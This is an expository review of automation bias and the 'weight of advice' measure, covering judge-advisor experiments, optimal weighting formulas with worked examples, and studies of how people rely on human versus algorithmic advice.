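# Weight of advice as a common measure of automation bias and human advice-taking

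## Automation bias, advice-taking and the weight of advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking other available evidence. Aviation researchers named it in the 1990s, as computers took over more cockpit work, and others have since described it in medicine and military systems.

Research on advice-taking developed separately from research on automation bias, in the psychology of judgement. It examines how people who already hold an opinion settle on a final answer after hearing someone else's. The field usually measures this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first opinion towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. It is 0 if the person keeps their first opinion, 1 if they adopt the advice completely, and 0.5 if they move exactly halfway.

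In the best-known findings on automation bias, people in flight simulations follow a faulty aid more often than not, even when accurate instruments in front of them contradict it. In the best-known findings on advice-taking, people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. Researchers in the first field therefore worry about too much deference, and those in the second about too little. The contrast may arise because people trust machines more than each other, but the two fields also set different tasks, count different things and judge reliance by different standards. Any of these differences could produce the contrast, even if it matters little whether the advice comes from a machine or a person.

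### Automation bias and its two errors

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are electronic displays. They used the term automation bias for the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the cockpit, this means the pilot relies on the aid's message as a mental shortcut instead of checking the instruments.

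In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka divides these errors into two types. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the aid failed to flag, and a commission error by acting on an aid's directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

In the classic example of a commission error, from a cockpit simulation in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Some pilots would therefore have shut down the wrong engine anyway. For an omission error, Jovchevski and colleagues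 give the example of a pilot on autopilot who does not correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. They also cite Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who found that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists of every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

One of Skitka's experiments measured both errors at once. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, in which they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. The aid gave no message on six events and a wrong directive on six others. Students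 with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students who used the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, so relying on it was reasonable overall. Their errors count as a bias only because accurate gauges were on the same screen. Jovchevski and colleagues make this condition part of the concept. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias only if contrary evidence is available, such as visible discrepancies on the instruments.

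The cause of automation bias is less settled. Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations in the literature. According to Mosier and Skitka, people use the aid to save themselves the effort of looking. The other explanation is overtrust, which means believing the machine is more reliable than it is. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is the poor monitoring of an automated system by someone busy with other tasks. They attributed both to overtrust. Skitka's students provide some support for each explanation. On average, they guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time when it was actually right 94% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with overtrust. But the students who believed most strongly that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors.

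Researchers also disagree about what people do with evidence that contradicts the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people never consult that evidence, and strong when they are aware of it and follow the aid anyway. Only in the strong form have people weighed the aid against the evidence, perhaps badly, but a count of errors does not distinguish the two forms.

Simple remedies have done little to reduce automation bias. In a further experiment, Skitka added a second crew member, told some participants that they must verify every directive, and put the word "Verify" on some of the displays. None of these changes reliably reduced omission or commission errors. Training that named and explained both types of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

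### The judge–advisor experiment

In an advice-taking experiment, one person, the judge, estimates an unknown quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees the estimate of another person, the advisor, who answered the same question independently. The judge then gives a second estimate, which may repeat the first, match the advice or fall anywhere else. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) explains that comparing the judge's two estimates shows how much the judge used the advice. Usually the two people never talk. The advice is only a number, which leaves out charm, argument and politeness, and these no doubt matter a good deal when people take advice in ordinary life.

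Later researchers generally credit the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Sniezek and Buckley compared judges who formed an opinion before receiving advice, judges who saw the advice first, and judges who had only the advice. The comparison matters for measurement because the advice cannot have influenced a judge's first estimate only if the judge committed to it before the advice arrived.

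*Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) reports three experiments on the effect of seeing advice before making one's own estimate. In the first, students dated 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Some made their own estimate before seeing another participant's, while others saw the other participant's estimate first. Those who saw the advice first used it deliberately, but it also shifted what they regarded as their own independent view towards it, apparently without their noticing. They then expressed more confidence in the advisor's accuracy than people who had answered first, because the advice seemed to agree with what they already thought.

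Some people have no initial opinion for advice to shift. Yaniv et al. (2012) point out that decision makers sometimes know almost nothing relevant to a task and can only combine what others tell them.

An operator who sees an automated recommendation before forming a view is in much the same position as Koehler and Beauregard's students who saw the advice first. If the operator ends up agreeing with the aid, nobody can tell afterwards how much the aid influenced them, because there is no record of what they thought beforehand. Judge–advisor experiments avoid this problem by having people write down an initial judgment before they see the advice, but few cockpits or clinics follow that procedure.

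### The weight of advice

With a first estimate, a piece of advice and a final estimate in hand, the calculation is short:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge looks at a photograph of a stranger and guesses that the person weighs 150 pounds. The judge then receives advice of 170 pounds and gives a final estimate of 157. The judge has moved 7 of the 20 pounds between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. The final estimate is therefore 65% of the first guess plus 35% of the advice (0.65 × 150 + 0.35 × 170 = 157). The direction of the advice makes no difference. A judge who starts at 190 and comes down to 183 after the same advice also has a weight of advice of 0.35, because (−7) ÷ (−20) = 0.35.

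Weight of advice is a ratio with no units, so it can be compared across tasks as different as guessing a person's body weight and guessing the date of a battle. The formula is the same whoever or whatever the advisor is, which makes it a candidate for comparing reliance on people with reliance on machines. It is undefined when the advice equals the judge's first estimate, and it gives values below 0 when the judge moves away from the advice and above 1 when the judge overshoots it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, followed a common practice and reset such values to 0 or 1. Averages can also mislead, because very different patterns of individual behaviour can produce the same mean, such as 0.35.

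When the advisor is another person, people typically give the advice little weight. Logg and colleagues report that people in earlier studies moved 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice on average. Someone who receives the estimate of one randomly chosen peer should generally move halfway, because neither estimate is more likely to be right and averaging lets some of their errors cancel. People who move only a third of the way lose accuracy. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, likewise found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the advisor's. Giving advice less weight than accuracy calls for, in favour of one's own first estimate, is usually called egocentric discounting. Although the name suggests a cause, researchers still argue over what it is.

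The best weight rises with the advisor's accuracy relative to the judge's, and 0.5 is the right benchmark when the two are equally competent. A low weight is therefore not necessarily a mistake. A judge who gives a weight of 0.35 to an advisor with a much poorer record than their own could well be giving too much.

Compared with these figures, the results on automation bias look less like a plain contradiction. Skitka counted commission errors only on events where the aid was wrong, so the count leaves out the times students correctly followed it, and each student either pressed the button or did not. Advice researchers average over good and bad advice, and they let people move part of the way. If a judge moves 35% of the way towards a badly wrong estimate, the bad advice has had an effect, but nobody records a commission error. A high rate of commission errors and an average weight of 0.35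 therefore measure different things, and the difference between them cannot by itself establish that people defer to machines and resist each other.

### The same advice under two labels

Measuring both kinds of reliance on one scale assumes that a machine can be an advisor. Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, a dissertation that joins the two fields, argues that it can. Advice does not have to involve a relationship, since a hiker can take advice from a memoir, or a new employee from a manual with no named author. Even if advice does have to be social, people often respond to machines socially, and have even held funerals for bomb-disposal robots. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in decisions made with AI, the judge–advisor arrangement closely resembles AI-assisted decision-making because in both, a person receives a recommendation and remains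 responsible for the final decision.

Trust is usually defined as a state of mind, a willingness to take a risk on someone, whereas moving towards advice is behaviour. A person can trust an advisor without moving towards the advice, or move towards it without much trust. Prahl therefore treats the weight of advice as a measure of trusting behaviour, and only when the judge is free to refuse the advice and stands to lose something if it is bad.

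Even on a common scale, comparing people advised by a machine with people advised by a person is not enough to isolate their attitude to machines. If the machine's advice is better, people should give it more weight whatever their attitude. Asking people to choose between their own answer and an algorithm's is no better. As Logg and colleagues observe, someone who keeps their own answer may distrust algorithms in particular, or may overrate their own judgement and would have rejected a human's advice too.

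A label experiment deals with both difficulties. Everyone does the same task and receives the same advice, and the experimenter varies only whether the advice is attributed to a person or a machine. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, and all received the advice "163 pounds". Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. The advice was equally accurate for everyone (one pound off), and everyone had the same opportunity to use it. The label difference is the mean weight of advice under the machine label minus the mean under the human label. If the means were 0.45 for the machine label and 0.40 for the human label, the difference would be 0.05 in the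 machine's favour.

A label experiment cannot control what people read into the label. "The average estimate of participants from a past experiment" describes a crowd, and a sensible judge should give a crowd more weight than one stranger. In another of their experiments, Logg and colleagues attributed the same 163 pounds to "another participant". They varied the wording on purpose so that their conclusions would not depend on one description, but any label difference is still a difference between responses to a particular description of a machine and a particular description of a person.

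Logg and colleagues use "algorithm appreciation" to mean giving the same advice more weight when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm aversion, which is not simply the opposite, is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in 2015 in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

Comparing the weight given to advice labelled as a machine's with the weight given to advice labelled as a person's can show whether people rely more on machines or on each other, at least for one task and one pair of labels. It is harder to establish whether people use the two kinds of advice in the same way. If reliance on a machine differs only in degree, people weigh its output against what they already believe, as they would anyone's advice, and the machine label only raises or lowers the weight. If it differs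 in kind, people do something with a machine's output that they do not do with a colleague's estimate, such as no longer looking at the other evidence, and two equal weights could then result from different ways of reaching an answer.

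## Why people underweight other people's advice, and what the best weight would be

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives the best single estimate of how far people move towards advice. It pooled 346 average weights from 129 separate datasets, covering 17,296 people, and found an overall average of 0.39, a little above the 0.30 to 0.35 that researchers usually quote. The 346 weights vary far more than chance would explain, so 0.39 is the middle of a wide range.

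The experimenters' description of the advisor mattered most. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral (typically "another participant"), and 48% when the advisor sounded good, such as an expert. The judges' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. Payment for accuracy and the uncertainty of the question each seemed to matter when Bailey and colleagues tested them alone, but in a model that also included perceived quality, only perceived quality still predicted the weight.

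Bailey and colleagues conclude that people respond to how good advice is supposed to be rather than how good it is. Their model can't fully support that, because they left out actual accuracy, which they could code for only 35% of the figures. The difference between the weights people give to advice from poor and neutral advisors is also uncertain. It is statistically significant in the model (p = 0.037), but in their discussion they treat the two weights as equal.

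The true weights may be lower still. The pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights were never published, and correcting for this lowers the three figures to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41. People don't always discount advice, though. When the advisor was described neutrally, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts.

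### The best weight

In a sample question from Yaniv's experiment, two people's errors nearly cancel. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, the judge guesses 1905 and the advisor, another student, guesses 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge is 36 years too late and the advisor 39 years too early, but the midpoint of their guesses, 1867.5, is only 1.5 years off. Yaniv's judges gave advice an average weight of 0.27, which here would mean a final answer of about 1885. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet 28 of the 30 gave advice an average weight below 0.5.

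Errors do not always fall so neatly on opposite sides of the truth, and the advisor may be much better or much worse than the judge. To find the best weight in general, let σJ be the spread (the standard deviation) of the judge's errors over many questions, σA the spread of the advisor's errors, and ρ the correlation between the two. Assume that neither person is biased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the judge's error plus w times the advisor's, and the expected squared error is

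(1 − w)²σJ² + w²σA² + 2w(1 − w)ρσJσA

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and solving gives the best weight:

w* = (σJ² − ρσJσA) ÷ (σJ² + σA² − 2ρσJσA)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the advice and the judge's first estimate, and the numerator is the part of that variance that comes from the judge's error. The best weight is therefore the fraction of the gap that comes, on average, from the judge's error. If the two people are equally error-prone and their errors are independent, that fraction is half, so the judge should move halfway toward the advice.

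Suppose σJ is 10 and the errors are independent (ρ = 0). The table gives the best weight for each of three advisors and the resulting typical error (the square root of the expected squared error). Without advice, the judge's typical error is 10.

| Advisor's error spread (σA) | Best weight | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
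| 5 | 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 | 8.9 | 9.9 |

In the meta-analysis, the average weight for advisors who sound like experts was 0.48, which is close to ideal only if the best weight is 0.5. If the expert's errors are half as widely spread as the judge's, the best weight is 0.8, and 0.48 is further below it than 0.37 is below the best weight for an equal. If a poor advisor's errors are spread twice as widely as the judge's, the best weight is 0.2, so 0.32 is too high. Nobody knows the true ratios across those 129 datasets, but weights that run only from 0.32 to 0.48 suggest that people adjust to the quality of advice in the right direction, though not by enough.

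### When errors are correlated

Bednarik and Schultze derived the same best weight for independent errors and concluded that a judge should never completely ignore either estimate. That conclusion depends on the errors being independent, but people who went to the same schools, read the same newspapers or looked at the same faulty instrument will often be wrong in the same direction.

For two equally accurate people, correlation between their errors leaves the best weight at 0.5, because the numerator and denominator shrink in proportion. But it reduces the benefit of taking advice. With σJ = σA = 10 and a correlation of 0.5, moving halfway toward the advice lowers the typical error from 10 to only 8.7, compared with 7.1 if the errors were independent. As the correlation approaches 1, the two people make nearly the same errors, so there is almost nothing to gain from the advice.

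When the judge and advisor differ in accuracy, correlation between their errors shifts the best weight towards the more accurate person's estimate. For the advisor with a spread of 5, a correlation of 0.5 gives a best weight of 75 ÷ 75 = 1, so the judge should adopt the advice outright. For the advisor with a spread of 20, the same correlation gives 0 ÷ 300 = 0, so the judge should ignore the advice. A correlation of 0.8 with this second advisor gives −0.33, which means the judge should move away from the advice. Such an advisor tends to make the judge's own mistakes on a larger scale, so the advice usually lies further from the truth in the same direction.

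In theory, the best weight is 0.5 whenever the judge and advisor are equally accurate. In practice, 0.5 is a safe standard only if their errors are also independent, because two people are never exactly equally accurate, and correlated errors make the best weight more sensitive to small differences in accuracy. If the spread of errors is 8 for the advisor and 10 for the judge, the best weight is 0.61 with independent errors and 0.76 with a correlation of 0.6. Researchers can defend 0.5 for a randomly chosen peer, but they have no particular reason to use it for an expert or a machine.

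### What an imperfect weight costs

In the table, a judge who gives an equally accurate advisor 0.39 instead of 0.5 ends up with a typical error of 7.2 instead of 7.1. Egocentric discounting of a peer costs very little. In general, a judge who uses weight w obtains this share of the possible reduction in squared error:

1 − (1 − w ÷ w*)²

A weight of 0.39 achieves 95% of the possible reduction in error when the best weight is 0.5, but 74% when it is 0.8 and only 10% when it is 0.2. If the weight is more than twice the best weight, the reduction becomes negative, and the judge would have been more accurate ignoring the advice. Giving advice too little weight is therefore the safer mistake, because it loses only part of the benefit.

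Bednarik and Schultze asked how wrong judges can be about their own ability before averaging would be better. They let the judge misestimate the ratio of the advisor's error variance to the judge's own. A judge who overestimates that ratio threefold gives an equally accurate advisor a weight of 0.25, which removes 37.5% of the squared error, compared with 50% for averaging. Weighting by perceived accuracy beats averaging if the two people's abilities differ at least moderately and the judge has a rough idea of the difference. Averaging is better when the difference is small or hard to detect.

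Advice can also improve people's own estimates on later questions, a benefit these calculations leave out. In the first experiment of *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), students estimated distances between European capitals, some with advice and some without. Those with advice were off by 47% of the true distance in their first estimates and by 43% in their final ones, so moving towards the advice reduced their error by about 5 percentage points. Students without advice were off by 71%. The advised students' first estimates were already more accurate because advice on earlier questions had taught them roughly how large such distances are. Schultze and colleagues attribute about 83% of the total benefit to this learning.

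That percentage depends on an unadvised group in which some people guessed wildly, and the students whose first estimates were worst improved most. In a second experiment, students judged the weight of objects such as a hammer, and learning accounted for a similar share, 84%, of the benefit from the best advisor. Students with the worst advisor made final estimates that were, on average, slightly less accurate than their first ones.

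This learning complicates the measure because advice on earlier questions can affect a judge's first estimate, even though the judge commits to it before seeing the advice on the current question. A judge who has learned from an advisor starts closer to the advisor's view, and the weight of advice measures only the shift from that starting point.

### Anchoring and access to reasons

Discounting a peer's advice reduces accuracy only a little, but people also discount advisors who are clearly better than they are, which reduces it more. Whether they would treat a machine the same way depends on why they do this.

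One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number, whatever its source, and adjust too little. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested the effect of having a prior opinion. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. Half saw the name of the food, gave an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. The others saw six people's estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they had no basis for an opinion of their own.

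The students who did not know what the food was gave more accurate answers, with an average error of 66 calories against 76 for those who knew. The students who knew were more confident, and they kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. Their final estimates were about as accurate as an average of two random opinions, although they had six available.

Being listed first did not give an estimate much influence. Students who weren't told the food's name chose the first estimate on the list only 12.3% of the time, and their answers were about equally close to all six. In a second study, nobody gave an initial estimate, yet those who knew the food's name still had larger errors than those who didn't (76 calories versus 66). They may have silently formed an estimate and anchored on it, so a version of anchoring could still explain the result.

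Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found a similar divide. People often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, although both groups got identical feedback about accuracy. People evidently know how to average, but often don't when one of the estimates is their own.

Yaniv proposes that people underweight advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. A judge who estimated 1905 can remember why, but doesn't know why the advisor said 1830. If so, people who know more should have more reasons for their estimates and discount advice more, and Yaniv found that they do. But a more knowledgeable judge also has a smaller σJ, so the best weight for a peer's advice is lower regardless of the reasons the judge can recall.

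A cleverer test separates the effect of the number from the effect of its label. Jaquiery, in the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, describes how Soll and Mannes collected participants' first estimates and later showed them again alongside advice. On some questions they secretly swapped the labels, so that participants saw the advisor's number as their own and vice versa. People gave more weight to the number labelled as their own. If they discounted advice because they remembered the reasons for their first estimate, they should have favoured that estimate even when it was labelled as advice.

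The swap is also evidence against anchoring on the number a person first thought of. It is weaker evidence against other versions of both ideas, since people might anchor on whatever the screen presents as their starting point, or make up reasons for a number they believe they chose. But the simplest explanation for the result is that people prefer their own estimate because it is their own.

### Overrating oneself

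People might also discount advice because they think they are better at the task than the advisor. They would only need to think they are a little better, since a weight of 0.39 is best for a judge whose advisor's errors are spread about 25% more widely than the judge's own.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. In two experiments, 89 people watched a cloud of dots for half a second, judged which way the dots were moving and stated their confidence. An artificial advisor then gave its judgement and confidence, and the participant made a final decision and learned the right answer. Each participant worked with seven advisors in turn. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, one was 20 points less accurate, and five were as accurate as the participant. Four of those five differed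 in how confident they were or how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

In the first experiment, participants had to learn about each advisor from the feedback. They guessed that they were right 55% of the time and the advisors 56%. Both guesses were about 10 points too high, but participants did not rate themselves above their advisors. They still gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, and they gave less than 0.5 even to the advisor who was 20 points more accurate. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants both their own accuracy and the advisor's before each block of trials, and the weight was 0.35.

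So people can discount advice without believing they are better than the advisor, though overconfidence may add to the discounting. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence was 69%, but they were right 46% of the time. Across both experiments, the more overconfident half discounted advice more, but only by about 0.03.

Zonca and colleagues also calculated the best decision on each trial given the information the participant had. Their standard is stricter than w* because it uses each side's stated confidence, and it maximises the chance of landing within 10 degrees of the right direction instead of minimising squared error. Compared with this standard, participants generally gave their own judgement and confidence too much weight and adjusted too little to what they knew about each advisor. In the first experiment, they raised the weight they gave an advisor by about 0.06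 for every 20 points of additional accuracy, when the ideal increase was about 0.17. The weights in the meta-analysis, clustered between 0.32 and 0.48, may have a similar cause.

Advice still raised participants' accuracy, from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. Zonca and colleagues report that participants missed an average of 13% in accuracy gains, with a range of 2 to 28%, but do not say what this is a percentage of. In the first experiment, participants fell 12 percentage points short of the ideal with the most accurate advisor and between 0 and 8 points short with the others. The average shortfall was just under 5 points and the actual gain was 9, which suggests that they missed about a third of the possible gain. The third of participants who weighted advice best improved by 13 points on average, while the third who weighted it worst gained at most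 2 points from nearly every advisor.

### Caution about bad advice

The remaining explanation is that people are wary because an advisor might be careless or incompetent. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, examined egocentric discounting together with how advisors acquire a reputation. Bailey and colleagues draw on their argument that the danger of bad advice matters more to people than the benefit of good advice. People would then treat an unknown advisor much like a poor one. The weights of 0.37 and 0.32 are close enough to fit this account, but they are weak evidence for it because Bailey and colleagues' own model distinguishes between them.

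Suspicion that an advisor might mislead on purpose can also lower the weight of advice. Jaquiery had people date historical events with advice from two equally accurate advisors. Participants read that one would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. Even when they rated the advice as honest, participants gave the suspect advisor a weight of 0.48 and the trusted one 0.67. In a second experiment, which used groups of advisors instead of individuals, the weights were 0.44 and 0.55. Both studies were small, with 17 and 46 participants.

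Suspicion does not necessarily explain why people ordinarily discount advice. In Jaquiery's first experiment, the advice was off by about 8 years on average and participants' first estimates by 19, so the best weight on the advice was roughly 0.85 if the errors were independent. In the second experiment, it was roughly 0.74. Participants gave the advice less weight than this in both experiments, even when they had good reason to trust their advisors.

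The advisors in Zonca and colleagues' experiment had no motives. Participants knew that the advisors were artificial and performed consistently, and they could check every piece of advice against the right answer, so any caution was not a response to anything in the experiment. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* gives an evolutionary argument for caution. It argues that people's own minds serve their interests, while others may give them misleading information, so it makes sense for people to favour their own beliefs by default. Jaquiery argues for a similar default, which a few rounds with a reliable advisor would not change. Such a default would fit nearly all of these results, including those from the swapped labels, which makes it hard to test.

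It would also apply to machines, unless people suspend it for them. Participants gave Zonca and colleagues' artificial advisors weights of 0.36 and 0.35, close to the 0.39 in the meta-analysis, which mostly covers advice from people. But the tasks differed, and Zonca and colleagues never presented the same advice as coming from a person.

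## Automation bias expressed as a weight of advice

People gave Zonca and colleagues' artificial advisors a weight of about 0.35, roughly what they give each other and less than accuracy called for. That looks like the opposite of automation bias, but it depends on the definition. In terms of weights, automation bias could mean any of these:

- favouring the machine, by giving it more weight than a person who offers the same advice
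- overweighting the machine, by giving it more than the best weight
- following the machine into error, by giving any weight to its advice when that advice is wrong

Researchers use "automation bias" in three senses. Label experiments measure whether people favour machines. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as overweighting an AI's information relative to one's own. Skitka counts commission errors, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice. Someone can do one of these things without the others, so two researchers can watch the same behaviour and disagree about whether it is biased.

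### A worked example

Suppose a judge answers many questions, some with advice from a machine and some with advice from a person. The judge's and the person's errors each have a standard deviation of 10, the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 5, and all the errors are independent. By the formula for the best weight, the judge should give the person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the machine's a weight of 0.8, but actually gives them 0.35 and 0.45.

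| Advisor | Judge's weight | Best weight | Shortfall | Typical error at the judge's weight | Typical error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Person | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

This judge favours the machine, and would move further towards the same number if it came from the machine than if it came from the other advisor. The judge is right to favour the machine, because it is more accurate, but gives both advisors too little weight, especially the machine. The machine's weight should be 0.30 higher than the other advisor's, but it is only 0.10 higher.

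Suppose that on a single question the true answer and the judge's first estimate are both 100, and the machine advises 120. The judge moves 45% of the way and answers 109. Anyone counting errors would correctly conclude that the machine misled the judge. But at the best weight of 0.8, the judge would have answered 116, so underweighting the machine's advice made the error smaller.

The best weight minimizes error only on average, for a judge who can't tell which pieces of advice are wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve, a judge who always gives this machine's advice the best weight, 0.8, ends up further from the truth than they started on 25% of questions, compared with about 19% for a judge who always gives it 0.45. But the first judge's typical error is smaller, at 4.5 instead of 5.9. Counting how often the machine's advice makes people's answers worse can therefore make the less accurate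 judge look better.

The definitions can also conflict the other way round. Suppose a machine and a person are equally poor advisors, each with a best weight of 0.2, and a judge gives the machine 0.3 and the person 0.4. A label experiment would show that the judge favours people, although the judge still gives the machine too much weight.

With numerical advice, it isn't obvious what counts as following a machine into error. Suppose the truth is still 100 and the machine still advises 120, but the judge's first estimate is 90. The advice is twice as far from the truth as the estimate is. At a weight of 0.45, the judge answers 103.5, which is clearly better than 90, but at 0.8 the answer is 114, which is worse. Because the advice and the first estimate lie on opposite sides of the truth, the advice helps anyone who moves less than two-thirds of the way toward it. A sensible count of these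 errors would include only cases in which the final answer is worse than the first, not every case in which someone gives weight to bad advice.

### Favouring an algorithm while underweighting it

In an experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues found the same pattern as in the table's invented example. Participants made a visual estimate and then received advice. Some read that it came from one person, chosen at random from 314 participants in an earlier study. Others read that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.34 when they read that it came from the algorithm and 0.24 when they read that it came from the person.

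Logg and colleagues compared these weights with benchmarks of 1 for the algorithm's advice and 0.5 for the person's. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's, but they fell further short of the benchmark for the algorithm (by 0.66) than for the person (by 0.26).

The descriptions varied the number of people behind the advice as well as the kind of advisor, and the accuracy of the advice could vary too, so the difference of 0.10 between the two weights can't be attributed to the advisor's label alone.

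A weight of 1 is almost exactly the right benchmark for a judge who is a typical member of the crowd. If the algorithm averages the estimates of 314 people who are each as accurate as the judge, the formula gives a best weight of 314 ÷ 315, or 0.997. This holds even if everyone tends to make the same mistake. If a photograph leads people to guess too low, the judge has probably guessed too low as well, so holding on to the first estimate would not correct the error.

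But participants read only that the algorithm was "based on" the estimates, not that it averaged them, and an algorithm can use good data badly. Some judges are also more accurate than the typical judge. A boxing coach who guesses people's weights for a living may not share the crowd's mistake and should keep part of their own estimate.

If the benchmark is 1 and researchers reset weights above 1 to 1, as Logg and colleagues did in their main experiments, every departure from the benchmark counts as underweighting. With a benchmark of 0.5, people who give the advice too much weight offset those who give it too little, so some of the gap between 0.66 and 0.26 may come from the choice of benchmarks.

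The main conclusion, that participants underweighted the algorithm by more than they underweighted the person, still holds as long as the algorithm's best weight was above 0.60. If errors are independent, the best weight is 0.60 when the standard deviation of the algorithm's errors is about 82% of the judge's, and an average of 314 people's estimates should easily be below that. The exact size of the shortfall is much less certain.

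### The same weight on every question

A judge's average weight of advice can equal the average of the best weights even when the judge gets the weight wrong on every question. This can happen when people sometimes know things the machine does not.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants also had private information, which was valuable for some predictions and not for others. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not their information was valuable. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%.

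An average could hide the problem. Suppose the best weight is 0.9 for half of the products and 0.3 for the other half, and a judge always uses 0.6. The judge's average weight equals the average best weight, so a researcher who looked only at averages would find no bias. For products with a best weight of 0.9, the judge obtains 89% of the possible reduction in squared error. For the others, the judge gives the algorithm twice the best weight and obtains no reduction.

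Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced people's error by 25% by telling them which features of a product the algorithm considered, even when its inner workings stayed hidden. People who know that an algorithm already considers the price can concentrate on what it leaves out. A second intervention reduced error by 34% by encouraging people to stop averaging and to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction.

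The weight of advice can be very misleading when people adjust an algorithm's prediction for information it lacks. Suppose a judge expects a product to sell 80 units, given its price and the season, and adds 30 because a celebrity has just endorsed it, for a first estimate of 110. The algorithm predicts 100. It estimates the effects of price and season more accurately than the judge but has no data on the endorsement. The judge accepts the algorithm's figure, adds the same 30 and answers 130. The weight of advice is (130 − 110) ÷ (100 − 110) = −2. A researcher who resets negative weights to 0 would record that the judge ignored the algorithm, even though the judge accepted its whole prediction.

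### Following right advice and following wrong advice

Private information is one reason for people to follow a machine on some questions and not on others. They may also notice when it is wrong. A good judge would follow correct advice often and incorrect advice rarely, but an average weight of advice combines both cases into one number.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separated responses to correct and incorrect AI advice in ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases and switched to its wrong answer in the other 20%.

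The AI was right in most of these disagreements, which made up about a third of all cases. The figures imply that people were right in the end in about 52% of disagreements, and that always siding with the AI would have raised this to about 62%. They relied on the AI too little overall, but in disagreements where they were right at first, they still switched to its wrong answer one time in five.

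Berger and colleagues explain the results with signal detection theory, which here separates people's general readiness to take the AI's advice from their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They found both inadequate. Making people readier to take advice would raise both the 34% and the 20%, so raising only the 34% would require people to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

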